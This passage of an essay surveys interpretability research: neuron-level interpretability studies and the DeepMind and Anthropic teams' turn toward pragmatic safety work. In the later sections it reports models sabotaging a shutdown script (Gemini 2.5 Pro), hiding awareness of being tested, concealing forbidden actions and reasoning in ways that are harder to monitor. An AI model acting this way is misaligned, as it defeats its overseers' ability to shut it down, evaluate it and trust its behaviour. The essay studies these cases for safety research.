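Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons. If features overlapped everywhere, interference would create too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. On this view, researchers who gave up on neurons may have done so too soon.

Arora and colleagues provided early evidence for this, finding that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. This conflicts with *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where circuits needed far more neurons than features. Arora and colleagues also built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through neurons, which, unlike sparse autoencoders, require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

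Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes a much broader claim. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Many recent language models have neurons that multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of the other sum determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it. Cammarata judges these two cases, which he calls "poles", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

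Earlier counts were far lower. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, and so does the definition of a job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth into neighbouring meanings recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might say it had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on such choices and on how many weak activations to count, and offers it as a rough guide.

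The evidence from image models is easier to assess because it comes from changing the network. Cammarata first found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After the architecture was improved, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also withdraws the best-known example of superposition, the car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread over dog neurons. No later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit like it. This weakens the original case for superposition, but "easy to interpret" is a person's judgement, and language models may differ from image classifiers.

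### Testing neurons in language models

Curt Tigges, who had earlier followed circuits through Pythia's training, led a more systematic study at Goodfire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, it rose by 0.058, which lowers the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token by about 6%.

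They then looked at what the strong activations do. For each one, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones used it, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
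- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
- A model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy, since anyone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. The second is much harder to pass with a vague description, because the simulated activations have to work inside the network.

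At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested three common objections to neurons by looking at what neurons write to the stream instead of only at what activates them:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| One neuron responds to unrelated inputs | It contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
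| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these stood for related concepts |

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates the first result. It activates on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model's output toward "John". Its output is therefore easy to describe, though a circuit explanation would still have to show how both prompts activate it.

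In a companion article, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

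### More neurons in larger models

The Goodfire sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within it. These are the results for the four families of dense models:

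| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose, to 286,000 per token, which is more than anyone could read. These counts are for keeping the model's whole prediction almost intact, so a circuit for a single choice, such as "Mary" over "John", might need far fewer.

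The 7.8% also leaves out an expert that is always on in the Goodfire model. With this expert included, inneratom-ai found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, and a more efficient selection needs 12%. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens into groups with a simple clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The same may not be true of the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%.

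Another open question is which texts the descriptions work on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing them on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations like these, and a description based on familiar text could fail in them.

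I think the biggest gap for circuit research is between a readable neuron and a readable circuit.

Few neurons recur from one example of a task to the next, so clear labels for individual neurons don't explain how the network does the task as a whole. Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers, so they don't cover attention, and if Linsefors is right about superposition in the residual stream, researchers will need a different unit there.

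### Two laboratories change their priorities

All three proposals serve the larger goal of explaining everything a network computes. This complete reverse engineering was once the main aim of the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but both teams have since moved towards nearer-term uses in safety.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains the DeepMind team's decision. Several of the team had built the circuit-search methods of earlier years, and the team said it was disappointed with the progress of this work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors that show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Current models also reason at length, use tools and hold long conversations, which makes their behaviour much more complex than a single prediction.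 The team saw no sign that networks designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough for leading models.

They propose instead choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and measuring success on the task. They regret spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, because nobody knew what a given score meant for practical use. They also tested the prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

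Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and made the prompt clearer. After that it always complied.

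Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models are thinking at other levels of detail. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the demand for investigations after models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

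*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is an example of this kind of work. The researchers train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method doesn't explain how the model reached that belief. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the describing model can also make things up, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which reduces the problem of made-up descriptions but doesn't make the descriptions traceable.

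### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives two main reasons to keep pursuing full explanations. First, different internal causes can produce the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming, and a full explanation could help researchers tell them apart much faster than a series of outside tests. Second, future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

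Gao also disputes that the field has stalled. The indirect object circuit of 2022 had 26 heads of 64 channels each and left the MLP layers unexplained, while the sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison makes the newer work look better than it is, as Gao partly concedes, because the sparse circuits come from models trained to be easy to read.

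One reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and any part left out could invalidate the explanation. The reader added that if the goal is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, it hardly differs from the pragmatic approach. Another reader defended Gao on different grounds, arguing that developers who keep adjusting a model until a warning signal disappears may be left with the same problem in a form the signal misses. That reader said understanding the cause would let developers fix the problem itself.

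That last argument is a good reason to keep some people working on complete explanations, but it depends on the explanations arriving in time. The disagreement is partly about how much effort this work should get. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want complete reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several, and they admit that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries. But they want to judge reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would rather use stricter tests of the explanations themselves, such as replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from their descriptions and checking that it still works. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, and suggests a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model OpenAI released in 2018, as the next target.
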